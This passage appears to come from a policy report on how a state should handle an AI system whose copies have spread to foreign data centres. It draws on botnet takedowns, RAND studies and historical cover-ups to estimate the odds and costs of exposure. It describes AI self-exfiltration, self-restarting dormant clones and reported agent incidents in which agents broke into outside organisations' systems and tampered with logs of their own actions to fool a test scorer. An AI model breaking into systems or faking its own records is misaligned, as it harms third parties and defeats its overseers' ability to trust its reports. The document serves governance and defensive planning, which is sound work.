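| GameOver Zeus (2014) | US courts, police in more than ten countries, and over a dozen companies | Months of preparation before 30 May, according to CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) | About 69% of the infections by July, though cut off from the criminals |
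| Retadup (2019) | French police, the FBI and Avast | About three months from Avast's approach to the French police | Probably the worm on any machine that did not contact the server again |
| Emotet (2021) | Authorities in eight countries, coordinated by Europol and Eurojust | About three months from the seizure of the servers to the mass removal | The ability to rebuild, since the botnet was back within ten months |

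The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that GameOver Zeus infections had fallen by only 31%, although nearly all the active machines were out of the criminals' control. Cutting a botnet off from its operators took days once everyone was ready, but cleaning the machines took far longer, and with Conficker it was never finished. A Rendon Group review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security found that the alliance regarded the unfinished cleanup as its biggest failure, though some members doubted that cleaning every machine had ever been realistic.

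Emotet's return is the more worrying result. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine as partners, and in April 2021 police removed the malware from infected computers everywhere. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* called the comeback surprising because of that removal. European police have since planned for malware to come back. In Operation Endgame, a series of takedowns that Europol has coordinated since May 2024, police spent the
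second round, a year later, pursuing the successors of malware they had already hit.

These cases may exaggerate how often a state needs help, because countries don't issue a joint press release when one of them cleans up a small botnet on its own servers. But the cases do show that even the United States and France, with their technical resources, relied on partners when most of the infected machines were abroad.

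### How an AI system differs from a botnet

Conficker's developers read about the measures against them and wrote a new version. A capable AI system might make such changes itself, and each copy could try a different one. A takedown that depends on a flaw in the system's behaviour, as the removal of Retadup did, might then work only once. There is still little evidence for this ability, because the models that AISI tested up to late 2025 did poorly at keeping access to new machines.

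The need for computing power helps the state. Millions of Conficker infections survived because they were on computers that nobody maintained. The Rendon Group cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the necessary security update in January 2009, more than two months after Microsoft released it. A data centre, by contrast, has staff, billing records and a way to cut a customer off within minutes. If the model in the hypothetical needs a data centre to run, a willing host state could remove it from its territory much faster than anyone removed Conficker.

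The weights are a harder problem, because a takedown can shut down every running copy and still miss a file on a disk. If one saved copy starts up again and doubles every two days, there will be 20 copies after about nine days. In Gruetzemacher's scenario of dormant clones, a small program reads the news and restarts the system when governments seem to be relaxing their emergency measures. The system would need skills that no current system has shown over such a long period. But an ordinary thief who kept the weights on a hard drive could also restart the system later, and nobody could rule that out by searching servers.

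A takedown therefore needs a second stage after the shutdown. Investigators have to find out who holds the files, and companies have to keep checking new customers for traces of the model. Foreign governments may matter more at this stage than during the shutdown, because they would have to watch for the system for months.

### Who has to cooperate in the proposed responses

Gruetzemacher's framework sorts the possible measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers anything up to shutting down a single data centre, including cases that a developer can stop without outside help. Class 1 covers shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and includes a coordinated international response. Class 2 means cutting off power and other essential services over a wide area, which could itself be catastrophic.

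The hypothetical does not fit these classes well. Its 14 copies are in more than one data centre, but the firms involved could switch them off without disrupting anyone else. A few ordinary requests to companies abroad would do less damage than most Class 1 measures, but they need more international cooperation than anything in Class 0. Who controls the machines matters more to an official than how many data centres they are in.

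The official is in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a highly capable system has escaped but before it has built up reserves, while it still depends on computers that people can identify. The copies in the hypothetical may have had human help to escape, but the same reasoning applies, because their servers are easiest to find and shut down now.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from cases in which a system works against its operators. For accidents, governments could agree beforehand on automatic "circuit-breakers", including simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Against a system working against its operators, they would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Both responses need foreign partners, but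 the second needs them for longer, because the system could start again if one country ended its measures early.

The most direct study of whether a state could stop such a system without foreign help is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND. Vermeer examined three extreme measures to assess whether the United States could stop a globally distributed and catastrophically dangerous AI system by itself at short notice.

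The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers. The explosions would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers unless the state communicated with them beforehand, so even this supposedly unilateral measure would need other governments' understanding.

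A state's ability to shut down the internet depends on how much of it the state controls. The most effective method would be to have the largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but most of these operators are probably based outside the United States. America could more easily disable the servers at the top of the domain name system, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered there, with the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But most name lookups would still work for about a day from stored copies, and an AI system could use numerical addresses instead. Physically disconnecting the networks would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables.

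Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs to hunt the system down or use up the computing power it needs. He considers this option relatively more promising but highly speculative, and such programs might themselves get out of control. He concludes that governments would have to rely on rapid action with partners, which requires planning before the crisis.

His conclusion applies only partly to a system with a few dozen copies. He assumed that the system was already a catastrophic threat, and he left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which an official would try first. The problem of control still applies. If the United States, which has more influence over the internet's infrastructure than any other state, could not be confident of stopping a widespread system alone, a smaller origin state has even less reason for confidence.

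Current and former officials and researchers reached a similar view in four exercises RAND ran in 2025, in which they advised an imaginary US president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. In the second half of each exercise, the players learned that AI agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide. All four groups called international cooperation vital, including with China, and wanted a back channel to Beijing already in place when the crisis began.

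This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenario had already placed the agents all over the world. The first half is more informative, because the players struggled when they did not yet know who was behind the attack. They thought the best response to a Chinese attack would rule out the best response to a rogue AI. Mobilising against China in the Taiwan Strait would make it very hard to ask China to help lock down networks a week later. An origin state usually has an advantage here. Its developer can recognise the model, so the origin state can tell a host state what the system is before the host state decides somebody is attacking it.

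### When foreign help is unnecessary, refused or impossible

Foreign help is unnecessary if the origin state controls something that every copy needs, such as a server that gives the copies their instructions or the cloud company that owns all their machines. The state should first confirm that the copies do depend on it. It can test this by cutting off one copy's access and watching whether that copy stops, though the test may alert whoever is running the others.

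A state can also manage alone if the copies are not multiplying and could do little damage before their rented computing time runs out. In other cases, foreign help may come too late to stop the spread. If thousands of people have already downloaded the weights, no group of governments can recover every copy. Host states could still protect hospitals and banks from the system, so the official would ask for help limiting the damage instead of help with a takedown.

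The hypothetical lies in between. An order to the cloud company would remove half of the estimated 20 copies, but it would also warn the thief or the system that someone was looking. Suppose the copies double every two days. If the company shuts down its ten servers now, ten copies remain, and by tomorrow there will be about 14. If the official instead spends that day persuading the four local firms to act at the same time, there will be about 28 copies. Removing 70% of them, the share that investigators had found at the start, leaves about eight. Waiting a day for a joint takedown is therefore better than acting at once, as long as the investigators keep up with the new copies. Waiting two weeks for a formal agreement would be far worse, because the 20 copies would grow to more than 2,500.

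If people are copying the system by hand, as the investigators believe, the official has more time, and calls to the four firms may be enough to shut down the known servers. The official would still need the host states' police to catch the thief and find the other disk. If the copying is automatic, the domestic order gives the official about two days, and the case for asking the host states for help is much stronger.

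One of them, a rival, may refuse because it suspects a trick or wants to keep the model for itself. Help from the others is still useful. If the rival has only a tenth of the copies and the other states remove new ones as they appear, the old number would take about 48 days to return, according to the table above, as long as the copies don't all move to the rival's territory. The cooperating states can use this time to secure vulnerable machines and block traffic from the known servers. The operation against the GameOver Zeus botnet freed nearly all the active machines, even though the botnet's alleged administrator was in Russia and Russian police were not among the forces that the Justice Department thanked.

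A refusal also makes it more tempting to break into the refusing state's systems. Breaking in could be defensible if that state had only one or two copies, they were about to cause serious harm, and the intruders had a good chance of removing them on the first attempt. It makes much less sense if the state could restart the model from a saved file.

Other host states may be willing but unable to act. They may have no specialists who can recognise the model, or no law that lets them order a company to shut down a server at night. The origin state can give them a detection tool, a list of addresses and people who know how to use them, as the FBI did on a larger scale when it supplied the addresses of computers infected with GameOver Zeus. It should find out what the host state can do before explaining why it wants to know, because the host state learns just as much from the warning even if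 it cannot shut down a single server.

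## Estimating the chance that other states find out

So far nobody abroad seems to have noticed the copies. No company has complained of an attack, and none of the three host governments has called. Before treating staying silent as a real option, the official needs to estimate how long the copies will go unnoticed.

### Two steps to exposure

For a hidden event to come out, someone abroad has to notice it and trace it to the origin state, and then has to say so. Call the chance of tracing q, and the chance that whoever traces the event speaks up s. The chance of exposure is then:

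p = q × s

If q is 50% and s is 60%, p is 30%. Estimating q and s separately helps because those who are good at tracing are often the least likely to talk. A foreign intelligence agency may trace the copies within days and tell nobody. A small company may not know who attacked it but still publish everything it knows, which lets someone else trace the copies.

A host government that traces the copies itself has learned of the event, so strictly speaking exposure has happened even if that government says nothing. But the origin state usually starts to suffer consequences only when the other government acts on what it knows, and p is the chance that it does. The probability q is larger than p, and a government may know for months before it speaks.

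Usually several outsiders hold evidence. If there are n of them, acting independently, and each has the same small chance x of both tracing the event and speaking, the chance that at least one does so is:

p = 1 − (1 − x)^n

If x is 5%, the chance of exposure is 14% with three such outsiders, 51% with 14, and 92% with 50. These figures are too high if the outsiders are not independent. Four servers at one rental firm count as a single source of evidence because the same security team looks after them all, and three governments that use the same monitoring software will tend to miss the same things.

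The estimate also needs a time period, because the risk accumulates. A 10% chance of exposure per month amounts to a 47% chance over six months and 72% over a year.

### Victims, hosts and insiders

A foreign victim probably raises q more than anything else. A rental firm has little reason to look at what a paying customer is running, but a company that has lost data will search its logs, hire investigators and call the police. AI has also made the search much faster. After agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data, used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that this took hours instead of days. The copies in the hypothetical have not attacked anyone so far, which keeps q fairly low, but q could rise quickly if the thief starts using the model to break into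 banks.

Each additional host country adds an intelligence agency, a police force, and a set of rental firms and internet providers with their own records. The chance of discovery also depends on who controls those records. Ten of the 14 known servers belong to a cloud company based in the origin state. That company may keep quiet if its government asks, although a court in the host state could demand its records. The other four belong to local firms that have no obligation to the origin state. The rival is also more likely than the two allies to watch for foreign activity in its data centres.

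Insiders already know where the system came from, so they don't need to trace it. They include the developer's security staff, its lawyers and outside investigators, employees of the cloud company, and officials in several ministries. If 100 people know, and each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. The 1% is a guess, and people with security clearances may be much more discreet. But AI companies have trouble keeping secrets that many employees share. In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff about a security breach but did not disclose it outside the company, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, about 15 months later.

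Noticing strange activity is easier than learning whose it is. Investigators abroad can trace payments and network addresses back towards the developer, or they can recognise the model by its behaviour. A running copy of the weights would help them most, because many models name their maker when asked, and the host state could also compare the copy's answers with those of the developer's public models. If the agent runs on the developer's own servers, investigators can examine only its traffic and behaviour.

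A spreading system should therefore be easier to trace than the agents in the 2026 incidents, once somebody has found a copy. Finding a copy may be harder, because copies that run quietly on rented servers don't give victims a reason to investigate. They also release nothing that foreign instruments could detect, unlike Chernobyl, whose fallout was detected by instruments in Sweden.

### Why a government that knows may say nothing

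In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma" that governments face when they secretly learn that another state has broken international rules. A government that publishes its evidence of a hidden nuclear site, for example, may reveal which satellite, intercepted call or informant supplied it, and the other state can then shut off that source. Governments therefore sometimes keep quiet about violations they want punished.

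The same dilemma could arise over a spreading AI system. Suppose the rival knows about the copies because it has been reading the developer's internal messages. A public accusation would prompt the developer to look for the leak, so the rival might prefer to say nothing and keep reading. It may also want the model for itself, in which case it would copy the files from the server and leave everything running. Either motive lowers s, but the rival could still make the accusation later, when it would do more damage.

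Carnegie and Carson also identify a partial solution. If an international organisation can receive intelligence in confidence and act on it, a government can report a violation without publishing its source. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear programmes. Governments have not yet set up a comparable body for AI incidents, and if Carnegie and Carson are right, its absence should keep more governments silent.

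This should not reassure the official too much, because a government can pass a hint to a journalist, or wait until someone else publishes evidence it can cite without endangering its own source. Waiting is now more likely to work, since private researchers traced several of the 2026 incidents from public records. Companies and researchers usually have no secret sources to protect, and researchers make their names by publishing. A sensible estimate might put s at 20% or 30% for a rival's intelligence agency and above 90% for an independent researcher.

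### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

The intrusion at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an AI company's agents causing harm that someone outside the company noticed first. The agents ran on OpenAI's models during an internal test. The dates below come from Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
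|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 | Hugging Face published a notice and said it had informed law enforcement | The public knew that an AI agent had attacked the company, but not whose it was |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI still did not suspect its own agents |
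| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's own network | OpenAI knew of a problem but had not connected it to Hugging Face |
| 20 | The two companies compared their evidence | Both knew that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI published a statement | Everyone knew |

Hugging Face published its notice within three days of the end of the intrusion, although it did not know which model had powered the agents. An official who expects a victim to stay silent until it can name the culprit may therefore have much less time than planned.

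Once the companies compared evidence, tracing the intrusion to OpenAI took less than a day. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored with another firm, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers, a direct clue to the developer. Even without that clue, the list of suspects was short. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reported that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote afterwards that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

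Neither Hugging Face's nor OpenAI's detection worked especially well. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of that year's incidents, notes that Hugging Face's security system recognised the attack but did not rate it as serious enough to alert the staff on call. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages for each other, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July had not understood what those messages meant. A government that depends on a developer for information may learn of an event after the victims do.

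According to Fox Business, Reuters reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible. *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days* (Paganini, 2026) adds, from the same report, that OpenAI's staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) repeated Reuters' account, so it is not independent confirmation. The published reporting does not support some retellings in which the FBI telephoned OpenAI with the news.

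OpenAI maintains that its own monitoring led to the discovery. It also told Reuters that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them, and the FBI declined to comment. The accounts are compatible if the FBI knew about the hack first but did not know who was behind it. The FBI does not contact OpenAI in any of them.

The order of events matters to the official regardless of who made the telephone calls. Both companies are American, so the police who heard from the victim worked for the same government that would have had to handle a disclosure. If the victim had been a German company, the German police could have had a case file several days before anyone in Washington knew that an American company was responsible.

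### What came out afterwards

OpenAI's statement of 21 July covered only part of what its agents had done. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. The technical report in August named one affected platform, Modal, but left another firm anonymous. On Modal, the agents had taken over a customer's application.

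OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident independently, but only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They found that agents had put a lot of effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions to fool the software that scored the test. This gives officials reason to be cautious about a developer's records and to expect that records held elsewhere may contradict them.

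Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, became public because the company searched its own records. It announced on 30 July that its Claude models had reached the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a later review found a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. In the most serious incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. As far as is known, none of the affected systems' owners had publicly blamed Anthropic before its announcement. Outsiders can evidently hold evidence without recognising it, especially when the damage is small.

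Researchers then began to find activity that the developers had not announced. Transluce, the research firm that later warned Canada, searched the records of urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses and keeps the results. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that it found three occasions between 25 May and 21 June when agents that could not get data in the normal way looked for security weaknesses in the sites that held it. One of the sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce linked two of the three to OpenAI's agents by their targets, tactics and timing.

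The same pattern of behaviour appeared in the records as early as 6 March, about two months before the first activity described in OpenAI's technical report. The link to OpenAI is weaker for this earliest activity, because someone else could have produced the same pattern. Still, Transluce pieced together activity on several websites, including American and Australian ones, from records that anyone could search. A foreign intelligence agency could have done the same without revealing its sources.

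In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, found that agents had used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face as early as 13 May. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, reports that OpenAI had already disclosed part of that day's activity. The researchers thought the probing went further than OpenAI had described, but neither they nor the company found any connection with the July intrusion. A specialist at the security firm SentinelOne recognised the agents by their behaviour, which he said matched earlier activity "to a tee", and each published incident makes the next one easier to attribute in this way.

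The RubyGems incident is the closest to what an origin state should fear. In May, agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

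A European Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company had reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU, but not its agents' use of the German wiki. Whether or not the law required it to report more, the RubyGems incident bears on q because independent researchers, not the company, brought it to light.

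The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). One of its questions was whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. This stage would be especially dangerous for an origin state hiding a second event, because foreign officials investigating a known incident may come across the hidden one.

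### Why the known cases are a biased sample

These incidents all came out, but we can learn little from them about how often hidden events do, because any that stayed hidden are missing from the list. A researcher who lists ten exposed events can't tell from the list whether they are ten of 11 events or ten of 100. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge this problem in their own collection, which includes an incident only if somebody observed it and somebody disclosed it.

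The delays recorded so far are also bound to look short, because they leave out events that haven't become public yet. The Hugging Face intrusion took about a week to trace, while the RubyGems activity and the probing of 13 May took around four months to become public. Four months may not be the maximum, since an event from March 2026 that comes out in 2029 cannot be on any list yet.

OpenAI was not hiding the Hugging Face intrusion during the week before it understood its own role, and its employees reportedly did not know about RubyGems either. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how long a developer can overlook something than of how long a government can conceal it. A government can classify documents, threaten leakers with prosecution and ask friendly companies to stay quiet. But foreign intelligence agencies also watch governments more closely than they watch most companies.

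There are also no reports that the weights of these models spread to other computers. The agents drew attention by attacking or misusing other people's systems, which the copies in the hypothetical have not done. The cases are good evidence that victims, website owners and researchers abroad can hold enough information to trace an event, sometimes before the developer has understood it, but an official could not use them to put a percentage on p.

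### Setting a low, middle and high estimate

Since no reliable rate exists, the official should make three estimates and write down the assumptions behind each. Insiders need a separate term, because they can expose the event without anyone abroad tracing it. If i is the chance that an insider talks, and leaks and foreign discoveries are independent, then:

p = 1 − (1 − q × s) × (1 − i)

For the hypothetical, estimates covering the next six months of silence might look like this:

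| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The copies go offline within days, they harm nobody, and few people know | Some copies run for months, and the rival is watching its data centres | The copies attack foreign companies, and hundreds of people know |
| Chance that someone abroad traces the event (q) | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Chance that they say so (s) | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| Chance that an insider talks (i) | 5% | 15% | 30% |
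| Chance of exposure (p) | about 15% | about 40% | about 80% |

The inputs are judgements, and another official could defend different ones. Writing them down lets colleagues argue about a particular number, such as the chance that the rival would speak up, rather than about a feeling that the secret is safe. Asking somebody who had no part in the developer's security also helps, since people tend to overestimate how safe a secret is when they are responsible for keeping it.

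The low estimate should not fall close to zero just because the copies are gone. A takedown stops new evidence from accumulating, but it doesn't remove evidence that others already have. Rental firms keep billing records, and internet providers may keep traffic logs. Researchers found the RubyGems activity and the May probing of Hugging Face months after the agents had acted.

The official should revise the estimate whenever the facts change. A first foreign victim or a journalist's call to the developer would justify moving straight to the high column. The origin state's own actions can also raise the estimate, since word of a request to the four local firms could reach their governments the same afternoon. The official should work out the new value of p before contacting the firms, because afterwards the origin state may have only a few hours to tell the host governments first.

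## Estimating what exposure would cost

If a host government finds the copies next month, the origin state will suffer the disclosure cost, D, and the exposure penalty, R, at the same time. The two are hard to tell apart after a scandal because the same newspaper articles cover both.

To separate them, the official can imagine two states with identical accidents that become public on the same day. One told its neighbours, while the other said nothing until its neighbours found out. R is how much more the silent state suffers than the candid one.

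Silence can also cause harm that doesn't depend on exposure. If the thief uses a copy to rob a bank in a host state, the bank loses its money whether or not anyone learns where the model came from. A warning might have prevented the robbery, so the official should count the loss as a cost of silence, but not as part of R. The bank's lawsuit against the origin state belongs in R, because the bank can't sue until it knows whom to blame.

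### Where the extra losses come from

Other governments doubt what a state tells them after it has been exposed. Suppose the origin state announces after the takedown that no copies remain. A host government that trusts it can stop searching, but one that has just caught it hiding 14 servers will probably keep inspecting its own data centres for months and may block the developer's other products. The origin state can't easily remove this doubt because it can't prove that nobody kept a copy of the weights.

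Help may also arrive late or with conditions. A host state willing to send police to a data centre might first ask to inspect the developer, or demand the weights for its own specialists to study. If the copies double every two days, there will be about 11 times as many after a week of bargaining.

Host states can retaliate by expelling diplomats, restricting trade or banning the developer, and their citizens and companies can claim compensation. At home, ministers may have to resign and the opposition may demand an inquiry. The people who chose to stay silent bear these domestic losses, while the whole country, and often a later government, bears the retaliation and compensation claims. A minister may therefore fear exposure much more, or much less, than the national interest justifies.

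### Chernobyl, April 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. Just before seven on Monday morning, the first employee to arrive at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm, according to Kyiv Post. The plant evacuated about 600 workers because the Swedes thought the leak might be their own, according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*. The Bulgarian news agency BTA reports that the Soviet Union issued a brief notice later that day, after the Scandinavian countries had raised the alarm.

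Fear of exposure did come up in Moscow. In the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo April 28 1986*, a translated record of the Soviet leadership's meeting, Mikhail Gorbachev asked for a quick statement. Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently the ambassador in Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. Nobody in the published excerpt mentions Sweden. A later account, *They didn’t want to believe that the irreparable had happened*, says that Moscow admitted the accident only after the Swedes threatened to send an official request to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Both accounts may be true, since leaders can agree to publish a statement while their diplomats go on denying the accident.

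The leaders also knew less than outsiders assumed. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (National Security Archive, 2019) says the first official report to the Politburo claimed that the fire was out, the core was cooling and nobody needed to evacuate the city. The leaders did not hear that the situation was "catastrophic" until 29 April, according to Vorotnikov's diary entry in *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*. Foreign governments could not see this confusion and had good reason to treat the delay as concealment. Other governments could similarly penalize an origin state for concealment when it had relied on a badly informed developer and did not know the facts itself.

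The Soviet Union would have suffered much of the same damage if it had announced the accident honestly. In May the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union and six other eastern European countries because of the fallout, and an honest announcement would not have reduced the contamination.

The harm done by silence shows more clearly in how foreigners treated Soviet information about Chernobyl. According to an American memo, the whole intelligence community found the Soviet figure of two deaths "preposterous", but the figure was correct for the first day. The analysts had assumed that about 100 people were near the reactor, when the night shift was small. This is the clearest example of an exposed state telling the truth and not being believed, although American analysts hardly trusted Soviet statistics before Chernobyl. Openness would not have removed all doubt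 either. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) summarises a Swedish report which found that the Swedish public was not always satisfied "in spite of complete openness", partly because the information kept changing.

Retaliation against the Soviet Union after Chernobyl was surprisingly mild. The leaders of seven industrialised countries offered help and asked for information about the cause, and no affected state took the Soviet Union to court. Jack Matlock, a member of the US National Security Council staff, called the Soviet response a "PR fiasco" but advised against exploiting it too much, because he worried that doing so would backfire with the European public and corner Gorbachev in arms negotiations. A host state that wants something from the origin state may limit its retaliation for similar reasons.

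The domestic cost is the hardest to measure and may have been the largest. Cleanup workers wrote to complain of neglect, and in 1988 the physicist Andrei Sakharov protested to Gorbachev that a book on Chernobyl was being obstructed. Sarah Dunn, in an essay in Savranskaya's collection, quotes Gorbachev as saying 20 years after the accident that it had allowed so much free expression that "the system as we knew it could no longer continue". But the Soviet Union had many other problems, and honest reporting of the accident would also have discredited its nuclear industry.

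Some of the distrust that Chernobyl caused has lasted 40 years. On 3 December 2026 an explosion killed five people at a Russian nuclear weapons centre in Sarov. The centre reported that the site did no nuclear production, and Russia told the IAEA that the accident happened during an experiment with explosives (The Insider, *Russia tells IAEA that incident which killed five at nuclear center*, 2026). The announcement was unusually swift, according to Rescheto's *Russia* (2026). Even so, a Danish historian said the assurances reminded him of April 1986 (Kott, *Koldkrigshistoriker efter dødsulykke på russisk atomcenter*, 2026), and Novak's (2026) article was headlined *Putin možda prikriva novi Černobil* ("Putin may be covering up a new Chernobyl").

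Chernobyl can't account for all of this suspicion, because Russia has given its neighbours plenty of newer reasons for distrust. *Workers Killed at Russia's Sarov Nuclear Center* (Teige, 2026) reported that monitors in Norway and Finland measured normal radiation, which limited the suspicion because foreign governments did not need to take Russia's word for it. They have no comparable instrument for checking that an AI system has stopped spreading, so losing their trust would be more damaging for the origin state in the hypothetical.

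### SARS in China, 2002–2003

On 11 February 2003, China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about 300 cases and five deaths from a new respiratory disease, later named SARS. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* reports that China later acknowledged the outbreak began on 16 November 2002, 87 days before it told the WHO. The disease reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people. Estimates of the cost to the world economy range from $30 billion to $100 billion.

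Only part of the sum can be blamed on concealment. Nobody could have reported SARS on 16 November, because doctors did not yet know the disease was new. A doctor carried it from Guangzhou to Hong Kong in late February, after China's report, and infected international travellers there. A full warning in January might have alerted Hong Kong's hospitals, but China's neighbours would still have had to find and isolate the patients.

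The Transparency Policy Project puts the economic losses at 40 billion dollars and argues that silence contributed to them, because a shortage of reliable information fed the public fear behind the losses. In its account, the first news came from mobile phone and internet messages in Guangdong Province and from private reporting systems, which prompted WHO to question the Chinese government. Citizens were spreading the news, and the government had lost control of it, well before the government told WHO anything.

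The February admission was also incomplete. In early April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, assured reporters that Beijing was safe, but a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that the city's army hospitals held far more SARS patients than the official figures showed. On 20 April the Communist Party removed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, from their party posts. The same day, officials raised the number of confirmed cases in the capital from 37 to 339.

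The dismissals are the clearest example of R in these precedents. Health ministers rarely lose their jobs within weeks because of an epidemic alone, and Zhang lost his when the false figures came out. The top leaders escaped the penalty and presented themselves as the people fixing the problem. The penalty was also temporary for Meng, who was governor of Shanxi province by 2008.

Travel advice allows a rough comparison between a secretive government and an open one. On 23 April, WHO advised travellers to postpone unnecessary trips to both Beijing and Toronto, even though Canada had reported its outbreak openly. WHO withdrew the advice for Toronto after a week, under heavy Canadian pressure, and for Beijing only in late June. Beijing's much larger outbreak probably explains most of the difference, but a government with doubtful figures also finds it harder to show that an outbreak is over.

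The lasting economic damage to China as a whole was small. Its economy still grew by about 10% in 2003, and its false count of SARS cases did not drive foreign companies away. An official should not assume that exposure ruins a large trading power.

### Omicron in South Africa, November 2021

South Africa acted as advocates of early warning recommend when its scientists noticed an unusual variant of the Covid-19 virus. The government reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021, and the scientists presented their data to the public the next day. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries that evening. On 26 November, WHO named the variant Omicron and the United States announced restrictions on travellers from eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing.

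All of this loss belongs to D, since South Africa had hidden nothing. Tourism businesses lost foreign bookings just as their summer season began. Britain removed the countries from its travel list on 15 December, and the United States lifted its restrictions on 31 December. By then, Omicron was spreading widely in both Britain and the United States. Dutch officials had already found that the variant was in the Netherlands before South Africa reported it.

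If South Africa had not announced Omicron, it could probably have had a few more weeks of tourism, because nobody else had yet described the variant. But other countries were sequencing the virus too, and Omicron spread so fast that they would almost certainly have found it before the end of the year. Keeping quiet is also not a reliable way to avoid a ban, because the American restrictions covered Malawi, Mozambique and Lesotho, which had not announced any Omicron cases.

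*Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes how international health rules have rested since the nineteenth century on a bargain in which states give early notice of disease and others limit the measures that harm trade. South Africa gave early notice, but the states that imposed travel bans broke their side of the bargain. A host state that responded to a private warning by banning all of the origin state's AI products would do the same, and could discourage other governments from reporting.

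### Whether governments hide what others punish

Research on disease reporting supports the suspicion that punishment encourages silence. In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop analysed how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that reports were slow because some governments did not want to report, as well as because laboratories and clinics were weak. She concluded that better disease surveillance may not be enough unless governments also face less economic and political harm for reporting. Her data cannot include outbreaks that governments hid successfully, so they may understate the problem.

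WHO's announcements can add to those costs. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022), a study of border restrictions during Covid-19, argues that the information WHO gives out to coordinate a response can prompt the restrictions it advises against. An international body that received warnings about AI systems could have the same effect if it published them without any means of restraining how states react.

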